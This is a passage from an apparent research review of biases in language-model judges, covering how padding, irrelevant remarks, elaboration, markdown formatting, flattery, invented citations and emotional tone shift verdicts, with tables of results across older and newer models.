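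These results do not directly contradict the penalty for padding, because both studies used natural answers, and a longer natural answer usually says more. A judge could favour the extra content and still mark down an answer that repeats itself. The audio judges are at least a year older than the newest judges in the padding experiment, so their results cannot show whether spoken evaluation has since changed in the same way.

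### A request for concision can create a penalty

Developers can also build a penalty for verbosity into the judge's instructions. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) describes a method for training a small model to answer questions in other languages from English documents. During training, the model earned a higher reward for covering more of the reference answer's text, which encouraged longer and more complete answers. However, the judge's scoring criteria included concision as well as correctness and support from the documents. Only concise answers could score 1.0, and the suggested score for a correct answer with "minor verbosity" was 0.8.

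To measure the effect of the concision criterion, the researchers had two judges rescore the same answers without it. The Qwen judge's average rose from 71.50 to 73.35 out of 100, and the Llama judge's rose from 70.45 to 71.80. The criterion affects only some answers, so these average gains understate the change in the affected ones. If each affected answer rose from 0.8 to 1.0, the gains would mean that about 9% of answers were affected for Qwen and 7% for Llama. The researchers give no interval and do not report how much the averages would vary if the judges rescored everything under the old guide, so part of the change could be noise.

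The effect of padding can depend on which quality a judge evaluates, even without a request for concision. In one version of their experiment, Lukassen and colleagues asked the typed decision models about each of the six factors separately. Padding the worse answer raised its average probability of winning by 3.3 percentage points on level of detail and 2.1 on depth, but lowered it by 2.2 on relevance and 1.6 on accuracy. The effects are small, and the drop on accuracy is hard to justify because padding should not change any facts.

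The same added text could therefore raise an answer's score under a scoring guide that stresses depth and lower it under another. But the instructions cannot fully explain the penalty among the 2026 judges. Their prompt contained no request for concision, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding when given the same wording.

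## Does irrelevant text distract more capable judges less?

A judge has even less reason to react to a distractor than to padding, which is at least about the question. When Lukassen and colleagues added a remark about what one of the assistants likes to eat, five judges from 2026 changed between 1 and 7 more verdicts in 100 than chance would explain. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, the figures were only 4 and 5, so there was little room for improvement. Older studies found larger effects, but their methods differ, which makes the results hard to compare.

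The question comes from research on maths problems. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi, Chen and colleagues created a test called GSM-IC by adding irrelevant facts to school maths problems. GSM-DC (2025) controlled the amount of irrelevant material more closely. A model solving such a problem can go wrong by using a number it should have ignored. A judge only compares two answers, so a distractor has to affect it in some other way.

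### Four kinds of irrelevant text

The table gives four kinds of distractor that could appear when a judge compares two answers about why ice floats.

| Kind | Example | How it could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Remark about an assistant | A note next to the answers mentions that assistant A enjoys hiking. | The judge connects the remark with A's answer and favours it or marks it down. |
| Irrelevant sentence inside an answer | Answer A mentions that penguins cannot fly. | The answer becomes longer and less focused, and the judge may react to either change. |
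| Unrelated material around the item | Someone has copied a website's menu along with the question. | The judge loses track of the question or overlooks part of an answer. |
| Text that reads like an instruction | Answer A quotes a school worksheet that asks for one sentence. | The judge applies the worksheet's rule to both answers. |

Irrelevant text inside an answer, such as a sentence about penguins, makes the answer slightly worse, so a judge may be right to mark it down. An irrelevant remark outside both answers, such as one about hiking, leaves them unchanged, so any effect it has on the verdict is an error. Most of the evidence about judges concerns remarks of this second kind, which are also easy to add to existing pairs of answers.

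### The most distracted judges of 2023 were mid-sized

For the CoBBLEr benchmark, Koo and colleagues added a sentence such as "System Star likes to eat oranges and apples" to the judging prompt. They counted a judge as distracted if it preferred the answer that the sentence mentioned. Sorted by size, the shares of distracted evaluations are:

| Parameters | Judges | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | GPT-4 0.00, ChatGPT 0.06, InstructGPT 0.54 | 0.20 |
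| 40 to 70 billion | LLaMA 0.01, Llama 2 0.03, Cohere 0.14, Falcon 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 12 to 13 billion | Vicuna 0.78, Alpaca 0.81, OpenAssistant 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 7 billion | Mistral 0.02, Koala 0.10, Baize 0.24, WizardLM 0.27, OLMo 0.46, MPT 0.52 | 0.27 |

The 12- and 13-billion-parameter judges did far worse than those with 7 billion, which is not what we would expect if size alone protected judges from distraction. But there are only three judges with 12 or 13 billion parameters, and they differ from the others in training as well as size. Some of the low scores are also uninformative, because LLaMA, Llama 2, Koala and OLMo often failed to give a valid verdict. Without these four, the averages by size group are 0.20, 0.27, 0.80 and 0.26, so the 12- and 13-billion-parameter judges still do worst.

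Koo and colleagues also compared different sizes of Llama 2 and of Vicuna. This is a better test because models in one family have more in common. The larger versions were less distracted in both families, but the Vicuna result is stronger evidence because the larger Llama 2 models gave fewer valid verdicts.

The scores are difficult to interpret. Koo and colleagues compare them with a baseline of 0.25, which is how often a judge that guesses at random would choose the mentioned answer in both orders. But a good judge doesn't guess, and if the sentence mentions each answer equally often, a judge that ignores it and always chooses the same answer in both orders should pick the mentioned answer in about half of the pairs. We therefore wouldn't expect such a judge to score 0.00, as GPT-4 did. Either GPT-4 avoided every answer the sentence mentioned, or the published score counts something narrower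 than its description.

The scores around 0.8 are well above both 0.25 and 0.5, so the three mid-sized judges probably were distracted. Alpaca is a striking case because on ordinary pairs it chose whichever answer came second 82% of the time, and a judge with that bias rarely chooses the same answer in both orders. If the score requires the same choice in both orders, as the baseline implies, a sentence about fruit was enough to override Alpaca's bias.

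ChatGPT's score was low, but text outside the answers could still influence it. When the added sentence stated that 85% of people preferred one of the answers, ChatGPT chose that answer in 86% of evaluations. Unlike a taste for oranges, a claim about popularity at least looks like a reason to prefer an answer. GPT-4 scored 0.00 on both tests.

### The pasta remark in 2024

Ye and colleagues put CALM's pasta remark in the system prompt, the part of the input that holds the judge's general instructions, and tested it on 439 pairs from preference datasets. The last column gives the excess:

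| Judge | Robustness rate | Consistency rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.713 | 0.906 | 0.193 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.729 | 0.856 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4o | 0.790 | 0.925 | 0.135 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.878 | 0.915 | 0.037 |
| GLM-4 | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.070 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.785 | 0.904 | 0.119 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the OpenAI models, was the most distracted, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least. Between those two, the ranking doesn't follow capability well. GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4 Turbo, and GLM-4 did better than both.

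A judge can recognise a distractor and still react to it. When Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to look for possible biases in judging prompts, it identified the distraction every time. When it acted as the judge, the distraction still changed about 13 verdicts in 100 beyond chance.

On average, the remark changed more verdicts when it was about the better answer. Ye and colleagues infer that irrelevant information is more disruptive when judges evaluate strong answers. A simpler explanation would be that the remark counts slightly against the assistant it mentions, since a penalty, as with padding, can overturn more verdicts when it falls on the better answer.

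### The same remark in 2026

Lukassen and colleagues repeated the test on the same 439 pairs, with the remark about each assistant in turn. They also ran a control, a neutral note that one of the assistants identifies as a software engineer. The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts with its 95% interval:

| Judge | Food remark | Neutral note | Robustness rate, food remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 (2 to 6) | 4 (1 to 6) | 0.92 |
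| GPT-4o | 5 (3 to 7) | 4 (2 to 6) | 0.90 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 (−1 to 2) | 1 (0 to 2) | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 (1 to 4) | 2 (1 to 4) | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7 (5 to 10) | 2 (0 to 3) | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1 (−2 to 4) | −1 (−3 to 2) | 0.90 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 (1 to 7) | 2 (−1 to 5) | 0.88 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's excess was 19 in the 2024 test and 4 in Lukassen and colleagues' test, and GPT-4o's fell from about 13 to 5. Comparing the 2024 figures with those for the newest judges would therefore show a steep decline, but most of it would not be due to the judges being newer. Lukassen and colleagues put the remark after the two answers instead of in the system prompt, and they ran both older models at temperature 0, whereas Ye and colleagues used 0.7. A remark might influence a judge more when it appears among the judge's instructions, but neither study tested the effect of location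 separately.

In the 2026 test, the average excess for the food remark is 4.5 for the two older judges and 3 for the five newer ones. The decline is slightly clearer for the neutral note, from 4 to about 1. Even a perfect judge could have improved on the older two by only 4 or 5 points. The effect of swapping the order of the answers had room for a large decline, and it did fall sharply. On the same pairs, the swap changed 37 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for any of the newer judges.

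The older judges reacted about as much to the neutral note as to the food remark, so their verdicts probably changed because a note was present, not because of what it said. Gemini 3.8 Flash is the exception. Its excess is 7 for the food remark and 2 for the neutral note, and the 7 is the only result in the table that meets the study's definition of a bias. Low capability is unlikely to be the reason, because Gemini and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were the most accurate judges on these pairs. The food remark is longer and odder than the neutral note, which may affect some models more than others.

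The robustness rate alone would wrongly suggest that newer judges are more easily distracted, because it also counts verdicts that change by chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept 92% of its verdicts after the food remark, a higher share than three of the five newer judges kept. But on these pairs Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 change about 9% of their verdicts by chance, and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 4%. Most of the changes in Qwen's and Haiku's verdicts therefore have nothing to do with the food remark.

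The food remark also changed the newer judges' verdicts on mostly different pairs. When one judge changed its verdict, another did so in 14% of cases, compared with 8% when the first kept its verdict. The overlap was far greater for padding, so several judges evidently consider certain answers worse when they are padded. The food remark seems to change verdicts mostly at random.

None of the eight typed decision models had a large enough excess to count as biased by the food remark. On average, the remark lowered the probability of the answer it mentioned by up to 6 percentage points, and it did not noticeably raise that probability for any model. A score like CoBBLEr's, which counts how often a judge picks the mentioned answer, would miss this drop or even make the judge look robust.

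### Reasoning judges and a remark about hiking

A judge that reasons at length could notice that a remark is irrelevant and set it aside, or it could spend part of its reasoning on the remark. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this by placing the sentence "Answer B will go hiking this weekend" between the question and the answers. They compared two models without built-in reasoning to related reasoning models: DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1, which is from the same family, and Llama 3.3 70B to R1-70B, which is derived from it. GPT-4o was the fifth judge.

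The effect was largest on Emerton, a dataset of 100 preference pairs. The table gives each judge's accuracy in percent. The last column is accuracy with the remark on the worse answer minus accuracy with it on the better one.

| Judge | Reasoning model | No remark | Remark on better answer | Remark on worse answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 70 | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 68 | 56 | 82 | 26 |
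| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 80 | 60 | 87 | 27 |
| R1-70B | Yes | 78 | 74 | 71 | −3 |
| GPT-4o | No | 80 | 56 | 89 | 33 |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 68% to 56%, a drop of 12 percentage points that Wang and colleagues describe as an 18% decrease. Four of the five judges were less accurate when the remark about going hiking referred to the better answer and more accurate when it referred to the worse one. The remark therefore counted against the answer it mentioned, as it did with the typed decision models.

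The gap is a better measure than the loss of accuracy because it doesn't depend on accuracy without a remark, which was unstable. The same paper measured GPT-4o's accuracy on unaltered Emerton pairs once for each of four biases, and the results ranged from 66 to 80%. Measured by the gap, each reasoning model was much less affected than its counterpart. Both differences are above 20 points, which is hard to attribute to chance even with only 100 pairs. But each reasoning model also differs from its counterpart in training, so the comparison is less clean than switching one model's reasoning on and off.

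Emerton is also an extreme case. Lukassen and colleagues note that each of its pairs contains a GPT-4 answer and a GPT-4 Turbo answer, which are probably close in quality. In their tests of typed decision models, verdicts changed most easily on pairs from this source. Across all four preference datasets in the hiking test, the average gap was about 13 points for GPT-4o, 11 for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for R1-70B. So DeepSeek-R1 was hardly more robust than GPT-4o, which has no built-in reasoning.

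GPT-4o even kept more of its verdicts, about 90% on average, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-R1 and 84% for R1-70B. The reasoning judges may have changed more verdicts by chance, rather than because the remark affected them more. Wang and colleagues ran all judges at a temperature of 0.7 and don't report how often each judge repeats its verdict on an unchanged prompt. On Emerton, with the remark on the better answer, DeepSeek-R1 changed 24% of its verdicts but lost only 12 points of accuracy. About a quarter of the changes must therefore have been improvements, as we would expect if some of them were random.

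### Why factual questions seemed to protect DeepSeek-R1

On factual questions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy never moved by more than 4 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models resist distraction better on factual material. These questions had ten options with one correct answer, so the task was closer to taking an exam than to comparing two answers. The table gives each model's accuracy without the remark, followed by the share of choices that stayed the same with it, averaged over remarks on correct and incorrect options (all in %):

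| Subject | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 70B | R1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 57 / 92 | 97 / 96 | 50 / 83 | 45 / 75 |
| Chemistry | 49 / 76 | 95 / 92 | 47 / 85 | 26 / 67 |
| History | 69 / 93 | 74 / 95 | 68 / 95 | 53 / 84 |
| Psychology | 81 / 96 | 82 / 97 | 77 / 97 | 71 / 91 |

R1-70B, also a reasoning model, kept fewer choices and was less accurate than Llama 3.3 70B in all four subjects. DeepSeek-R1 was clearly steadier than DeepSeek-V3 only in chemistry, where it was almost twice as accurate. In history and psychology, the two were about equally accurate and about equally steady.

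Whether a model knows the answer explains this pattern better than whether it reasons. A model that has worked out the correct option has a firm reason to keep it, even if the prompt also mentions hiking. A model that is guessing among ten options may choose differently when given the same prompt again. Reasoning helps to the extent that it leads to the right answer, which it often does in maths and chemistry, but preference pairs may have no right answer to work out.

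Wang and colleagues also looked at how a distractor enters the reasoning. In one published case, the question was where a pear was at the start of a story. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning first described the hiking remark as seemingly unrelated. It then raised the possibility of a typing error in the prompt, moved on to doubts about how the whole problem was set out, and ended with the wrong answer. The researchers conclude that trying to make sense of the remark took the place of comparing the answers.

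That account is plausible, but one case cannot establish it, and this case is not typical. DeepSeek-R1 chose the answer that was supposedly going hiking, whereas on average the remark made judges less likely to choose the answer it mentioned. The written reasoning also may not reflect what caused the verdict.

Part of the effect seems easy to remove. On another dataset, Truthy, Llama 3.3 70B was right in 45% of pairs when the remark was about the better answer and 73% when it was about the worse one. After Wang and colleagues added five worked examples that showed how to disregard irrelevant details, the figures were 59% and 58%. This is the result we would want, because it hardly mattered which answer the remark was about, though they report it as a gain in one condition and a loss in the other. A general instruction to stay on topic left Llama's results almost unchanged, at 44% and 74%.

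### Irrelevant text inside and around the answers

Much less is known about the other three kinds of distractor. Koo, Ye, Wang, Lukassen and their colleagues all left the answers unchanged in their distraction tests. The closest evidence on irrelevant sentences inside an answer comes from Hu and colleagues, who found in 2024 that GPT-4 tended to reject long answers full of unrelated details. However, those answers contained far more than one stray sentence, and rejecting them was reasonable.

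A better test would insert one irrelevant sentence into the better answer and, separately, into the worse one. A relevant sentence of the same length would control for length, and human verdicts on the same pairs would show how large a penalty is reasonable. A capable judge might well penalise the irrelevant sentence more than a weak judge, because it is more likely to detect that the sentence doesn't belong. If so, the robustness rate would fall as judges improved.

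In JevAdvBench, a 2026 benchmark cited by Lukassen and colleagues, two unrelated sentences around the question changed 4.6% of the decisions made by Jev, one of the typed decision models. An observer's opinion changed 12.1%, so here too the text mattered more when it seemed to bear on the decision. Part of the 4.6% may be chance, because in Lukassen and colleagues' own tests Jev changed about 2% of its verdicts on preference pairs when it received the same prompt again. Two sentences are also a mild distraction, so the result is little evidence of how irrelevant text affects a judge that has to find the relevant passage in a document of many pages.

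Irrelevant text can also resemble the judge's own reasoning. Wang and colleagues separated the two answers with a phrase that sounded like someone pausing to think, which made DeepSeek models more likely to choose the second answer. The researchers suspect that these models treat earlier text as preliminary reasoning and later text as the conclusion. DeepSeek-V3 behaved similarly, so the cause may be training data the DeepSeek models share rather than reasoning before the verdict. Answers from reasoning models can contain such phrases even when no one intends to influence a judge, so the effect could also occur in ordinary use.

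Text that reads like an instruction might be the only kind of irrelevant text that distracts more capable judges more than weaker ones. *DistractionIF* (May 2026) found that larger models were less robust to instruction-like text in their reference material, possibly because they are better at following instructions, including ones not meant for them. However, the models in that test were carrying out tasks, not judging answers.

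Judges often read text of this sort, since an answer may contain a recipe, a draft email or a list of exercises. A model carrying out a task can visibly fail by following instructions in the reference material. But a judge only gives a verdict, and a line such as "preheat the oven" has no obvious way to change it. A quoted rule about length or format could change the verdict, because the judge might mistake it for one of its own criteria. *DistractionIF* therefore gives a reason to test larger judges on such answers, but it doesn't show that they would do worse than smaller ones.

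## Do capable judges respond to subtler signs of effort instead?

A judge that has stopped rewarding filler may still reward other features of long answers, such as extra detail, technical vocabulary, headings or an authoritative tone. These features often reflect real knowledge and effort, but not always. The hypothesis is that when two answers contain the same correct information, a capable judge tends to choose the one that looks more substantial, even though it ignores or penalises plain padding.

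Tests with crude padding cannot distinguish a judge that responds to subtler signs of effort from a robust one, because both pass. A better test presents the same content with and without elaboration and varies length and formatting separately. It also needs human verdicts on the same pairs, since people like some of these features too. Showing that judges have changed requires older and newer ones to evaluate the same answers. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 meet some of these conditions.

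### Terse and elaborate overviews of the Moon

In the most direct test, Xu and colleagues built answers of known quality. Each answer is an overview of the Moon made of six statements from a bank of 12 true and 12 false ones, and its quality is the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Half of the answers only list their statements, while the rest attach to each statement a clause that sounds authoritative but adds no information. The researchers assigned the clauses so that elaborate answers were no more accurate than terse ones on average.

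Each set contains 30 answers, five of them entirely correct. Each of 15 judges compared every pair in both orders, giving 870 verdicts per judge for each set. Judges were instructed to choose the more accurate and complete answer and to reply with only a single letter. Xu and colleagues used the verdicts to estimate the coefficient *c*, the advantage that elaboration gives an answer. The fourth column converts *c* into the chance that an elaborate answer beats an equally accurate terse one, ignoring any effect of answer order. The last column gives the share of the five correct answers that appeared in the top five of the judge's raw ranking.

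| Judge | Sets | *c* | Chance for the elaborate answer | Correct answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | +1.78 | 86% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 10 | +1.45 | 81% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | +1.32 | 79% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | +1.00 | 73% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | 73% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 3 | +0.63 | 65% | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +0.46 | 61% | 1.00 |
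| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 2 | +0.44 | 61% | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | +0.38 | 59% | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | +0.34 | 58% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | +0.22 | 55% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | 53% | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | 51% | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 38% | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | 27% | 0.12 |

The preference for elaboration generally falls with capability. Among OpenAI's models, *c* drops from 0.98 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.38 for GPT-4.1 and 0.14 for GPT-5.1, and the Gemini and DeepSeek chat models show similar declines. If stronger judges had moved from rewarding length to rewarding apparent substance, we would expect this preference to rise with capability.

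There are exceptions. Phi-4, which is small enough to run on one graphics card, has a lower coefficient than Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Claude models show no trend, and the weakest judge in the table preferred terse answers. DeepSeek-chat shows that a judge can have good judgment and still favor elaboration. Its raw ranking missed one correct answer in five, but after Xu and colleagues removed the estimated effect of elaboration, the ranking identified all of them.

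Xu and colleagues support the link to capability with a correlation of −0.84 between how many correct answers a judge found and how much the correction helped it. The correlation is partly circular because a preference for elaboration itself makes a judge miss correct answers, and the correction can't help a judge that already finds all five, as the researchers acknowledge.

The low coefficients of the strongest judges may also understate their preference for elaborate answers. These judges can tell that a statement about the Moon is false, so accuracy decides most of their comparisons. Suppose a judge ranked answers by accuracy and always broke ties in favor of the more elaborate one. Elaboration could then raise an answer above only the few others that were equally accurate, and a rough calculation puts this judge's coefficient at only about 0.5 to 1. By that standard, the values around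 0.4 to 0.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the DeepSeek-V4 models are not small. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 do seem close to indifferent, but the result for Opus comes from a single set.

The coefficients have no published intervals, and at least one is uncertain. Xu and colleagues report 1.78 for Llama on the topic of the Moon in their main results, but 0.99 for the same judge and topic in a comparison with questions about Python and algorithms. The two fits may have measured elaboration on different scales. The coefficient for the Python and algorithms questions was 1.74, so the preference isn't limited to questions about the Moon.

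The contrast with filler is less well supported than the coefficients. Xu and colleagues tested only GPT-4o-mini with obvious filler. It penalised the filler, but they don't say how strongly. The evidence for the full hypothesised pattern therefore comes from one inexpensive judge from 2024. This experiment doesn't show whether the other judges that favoured elaboration would also have favoured filler.

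### When verdicts can separate bias from quality

We can interpret these coefficients only because Xu and colleagues knew that the elaborate answers were no better than the terse ones. With ordinary answers we don't know that, and we can't infer it from the verdicts, because better elaborate answers and a larger *c* would produce the same verdicts. Xu and colleagues checked this on real verdicts by fixing *c* at different values and refitting everything else. The fit was equally good each time, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. A judge's preference for the first or second position is easier to estimate, because the same two answers appear in both orders.

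Software that corrects for elaboration will still return a number, but that number is determined by an assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to the feature being corrected for. The software therefore treats any correlation between the two as bias. Whether this helps depends on the data. LLMBar includes some pairs designed to make the worse answer look attractive. In one such group, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer in 40% of pairs, although it was better in only 13%. A correction that learned from human labels raised the judge's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, people gave longer summaries higher scores. After correcting for length there, the ranking identified 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%.

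One solution is to show the judge the same content in both styles. The two versions have the same quality, so quality cancels in the comparison, leaving *c* plus the position preference. Showing both orders separates those two. This design gave 10.8 log-likelihood units of evidence about *c* with 8 different contents and 172.7 with 40. Analyzing the same verdicts as if the two versions were unrelated answers gave exactly zero in both cases.

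The other way is to obtain trusted verdicts on a few comparisons and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the raw ranking does. With ten or more such comparisons, this check allowed no harmful corrections in 6,000 simulated decisions. But even with 40, it allowed only 59% of helpful ones.

For questions about pictures, the picture itself can show when a judge likes detail too much.

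### Preferring an informative answer that the image contradicts

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* begins with an example in which a model judges two answers to a question about the name of a park in a photograph. The first answer is that the image doesn't show the name. The second gives a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. The inscription doesn't exist, but the judge picks the second answer. When the same model answers the question itself, it correctly responds that the name isn't visible.

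The study calls this informativeness bias. An answer is more informative if it goes further beyond a minimal reply, with explanations, facts, context or examples. GPT-4o decided which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image and under instructions to ignore correctness. Human annotators agreed with it on more than 90% of a sample. The bias is then

accuracy when the better answer is more informative − accuracy when the better answer is less informative.

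Length bias follows the same formula with "longer" and "shorter". The table gives the results on a benchmark called MLLM-as-a-Judge, in percent and percentage points:

| Judge | Accuracy, better answer more informative | Accuracy, better answer less informative | Informativeness bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 26.7 |
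| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 9.9 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 19.3 |

GPT-4o was right on only 26% of the pairs in the second group. Greater difficulty alone can't explain the difference in accuracy between the groups, because a judge that couldn't tell which answer was better would guess and be right about half the time. Something about the wrong answers must have led GPT-4o to choose them.

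Gemini 2.5 Flash fits the hypothesis best. Length had little effect on its accuracy, but it did 41 points worse when the better answer was the less informative one. A benchmark that tested only for length bias would have found little bias in this judge.

To check whether the informativeness bias was only a preference for longer answers, the researchers had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair through repetition or wordiness, without adding information. They kept only the pairs whose answers ended up within five words of each other in length. The bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o, from 52.9 to 40.2 for Llama and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini, so length accounts for some of the bias but not most of it.

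The remainder may be somewhat too large for judges that dislike padding. The padding usually went to the less informative answer, because that answer is usually shorter. When the less informative answer was also the better one, a judge that penalised padding would reject it more often, and the extra rejections would count as informativeness bias.

The judging instructions are also partly responsible. They listed helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail alongside accuracy, and the first four are the same criteria GPT-4o used to identify the more informative answer. A judge that weighted all five equally would often choose a detailed answer with a mistake in it, whereas people evidently gave accuracy more weight.

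More accurate judges were not less biased. Phi-4-multimodal had the smallest bias and the lowest overall accuracy of the five (59%), though a judge that often guesses will have a small bias for that reason alone. The other four had accuracies within two points of each other and biases from 41 to 59. They seem to have made little use of the image, since removing it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only one point.

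The bias fell when the judge had to check the answers first. The researchers had the judge correct both answers against the image, merge them into a reference and then compare the originals with it. GPT-4o's accuracy on pairs where the better answer was less informative rose from 26% to 45%, still slightly worse than guessing.

### The same content in markdown

Formatting is another sign of effort, and it can change without any change in the information. Soumik presented the same content once in plain prose and once in markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bold text and lists. The score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, averaged over both orders:

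| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

If there were no ties, +0.76 would mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown in 88% of pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter answers but still strongly favoured formatted ones. GPT-4o was nearly neutral on both length and formatting. The smaller GPT-4o-mini chose markdown every time in a similar test by Xu and colleagues, so the preference for markdown can differ a great deal even within one model family.

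Some readers find formatted text easier to use, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73 to 97% for four of the LLM judges and 53% for GPT-4o. With so few pairs, the human figure could be off by 12 points or more in either direction. The judge at 73% may therefore not differ from people, but the one at 97% clearly favors markdown more than they do.

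Asking for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. The same request had shifted Claude's preference towards longer answers. The effect of reasoning before the verdict therefore depends on the cue, and reasoning doesn't make a judge more or less superficial in general.

### Where judges and people disagree

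*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared models' preferences with people's on five features of answers: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery of the user. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to have more of it, then rewrote the result to have less. Judges compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should be present in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

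People disliked most of these changes. They preferred the lengthened version in 34% of pairs, while four classifier reward models preferred it in 60%. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 21% and 48%. Both people and the models strongly favoured lists. For jargon and vagueness, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in more than half of the pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three generative judges: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their preferences differed most from people's on length and vagueness. Vague answers in this test touch on many aspects of a topic without explaining any of them, so a preference for them is close to what the hypothesis predicts. The judges also chose the more flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

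Two details weaken that reading. In the published example, the vague answer is also a list of headed points, so the judge may have favored it for its format. The questions also required expert knowledge, so the researchers supplied the human verdicts on vagueness themselves, and they set that standard knowing what the study was about.

The result on length also needs care. The instruction was to make the answer longer and change nothing else, but the paper's sample rewrite uses more formal vocabulary and adds information (a recommended 30 minutes of exercise a day and a reduction in cortisol). The additions explain how these judges could favour the lengthened answers when GPT-4o showed no such preference in Soumik's test. People penalise length too, so a judge that marked down two thirds of these longer answers would match the human rate, though it might still mark down the wrong ones.

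### Invented citations and emotional tone

Capable judges can penalize a sign of effort such as a citation. Lukassen and colleagues added an invented book, web address or quotation to one of the answers. The 2026 judges were biased against the better answer when it carried the citation, and this bias was no weaker than in the 2024 judges. The effect was strong in the typed decision models, which return probabilities instead of text. The median model was right in 66% of the original pairs, 81% when the worse answer had the citation and 41% when the better one did.

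This is weaker evidence against the broadest version of the hypothesis than it first appears, because GPT-4-Turbo invented the citations and some of them are implausible. A judge that recognises a made-up reference would be right to count it against the answer. It is not known whether judges also count real citations against an answer, and only a test that uses them could show this.

The result on tone is less relevant. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful voice lowered the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 LLM judges were also biased by tone. But an angry explanation of a maths problem doesn't look as if it took more effort to write. If anything, the judges prefer the calm, impersonal register of most reference texts. That preference could also explain the finding on the Moon overviews, because the authoritative clauses in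 them are written in that register.

Lukassen and colleagues cite one result that does fit the hypothesis closely. Jev, one of the typed decision models, showed no preference for the longer of two answers in another group's test, but its accuracy fell by 8.8 points when the rejected answer was written more elaborately.

### A new preference or an old one?

Suppose a current judge ignores filler and rewards elaboration. It may have acquired the second habit as it lost the first, or it may have had both all along. The table sets out what each account predicts:

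| Account | Older judges | Newer judges |
|---|---|---|
| General robustness | Reward filler and elaboration | Reward neither |
| Shift to subtler cues | Reward filler, care little about elaboration | Reward elaboration only |
| Old sensitivity | Reward filler and elaboration | Reward elaboration only |

The last two differ only in how older judges treated elaboration. Studies of natural answers can't show this, because elaborate answers are usually longer, so an older judge's preference for them would have counted as length bias. Once judges stop responding to length itself, the preference for elaboration becomes visible and can look new even if older judges had it too.

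The limited evidence favours the view that judges were already sensitive to subtler signs of effort and are becoming less so. When Claude-v1 preferred a padded list in 2023, it praised the list for being more in-depth, so apparent depth already mattered to it if that explanation was accurate. In the Moon experiment, the coefficients fell from one generation to the next for OpenAI and DeepSeek, whereas they would have risen if judges had shifted towards subtler signs. But the only judge from 2023 in that experiment, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, found so few of the correct answers that its result is little evidence of what older judges in general preferred. We have no comparison across generations for formatting.

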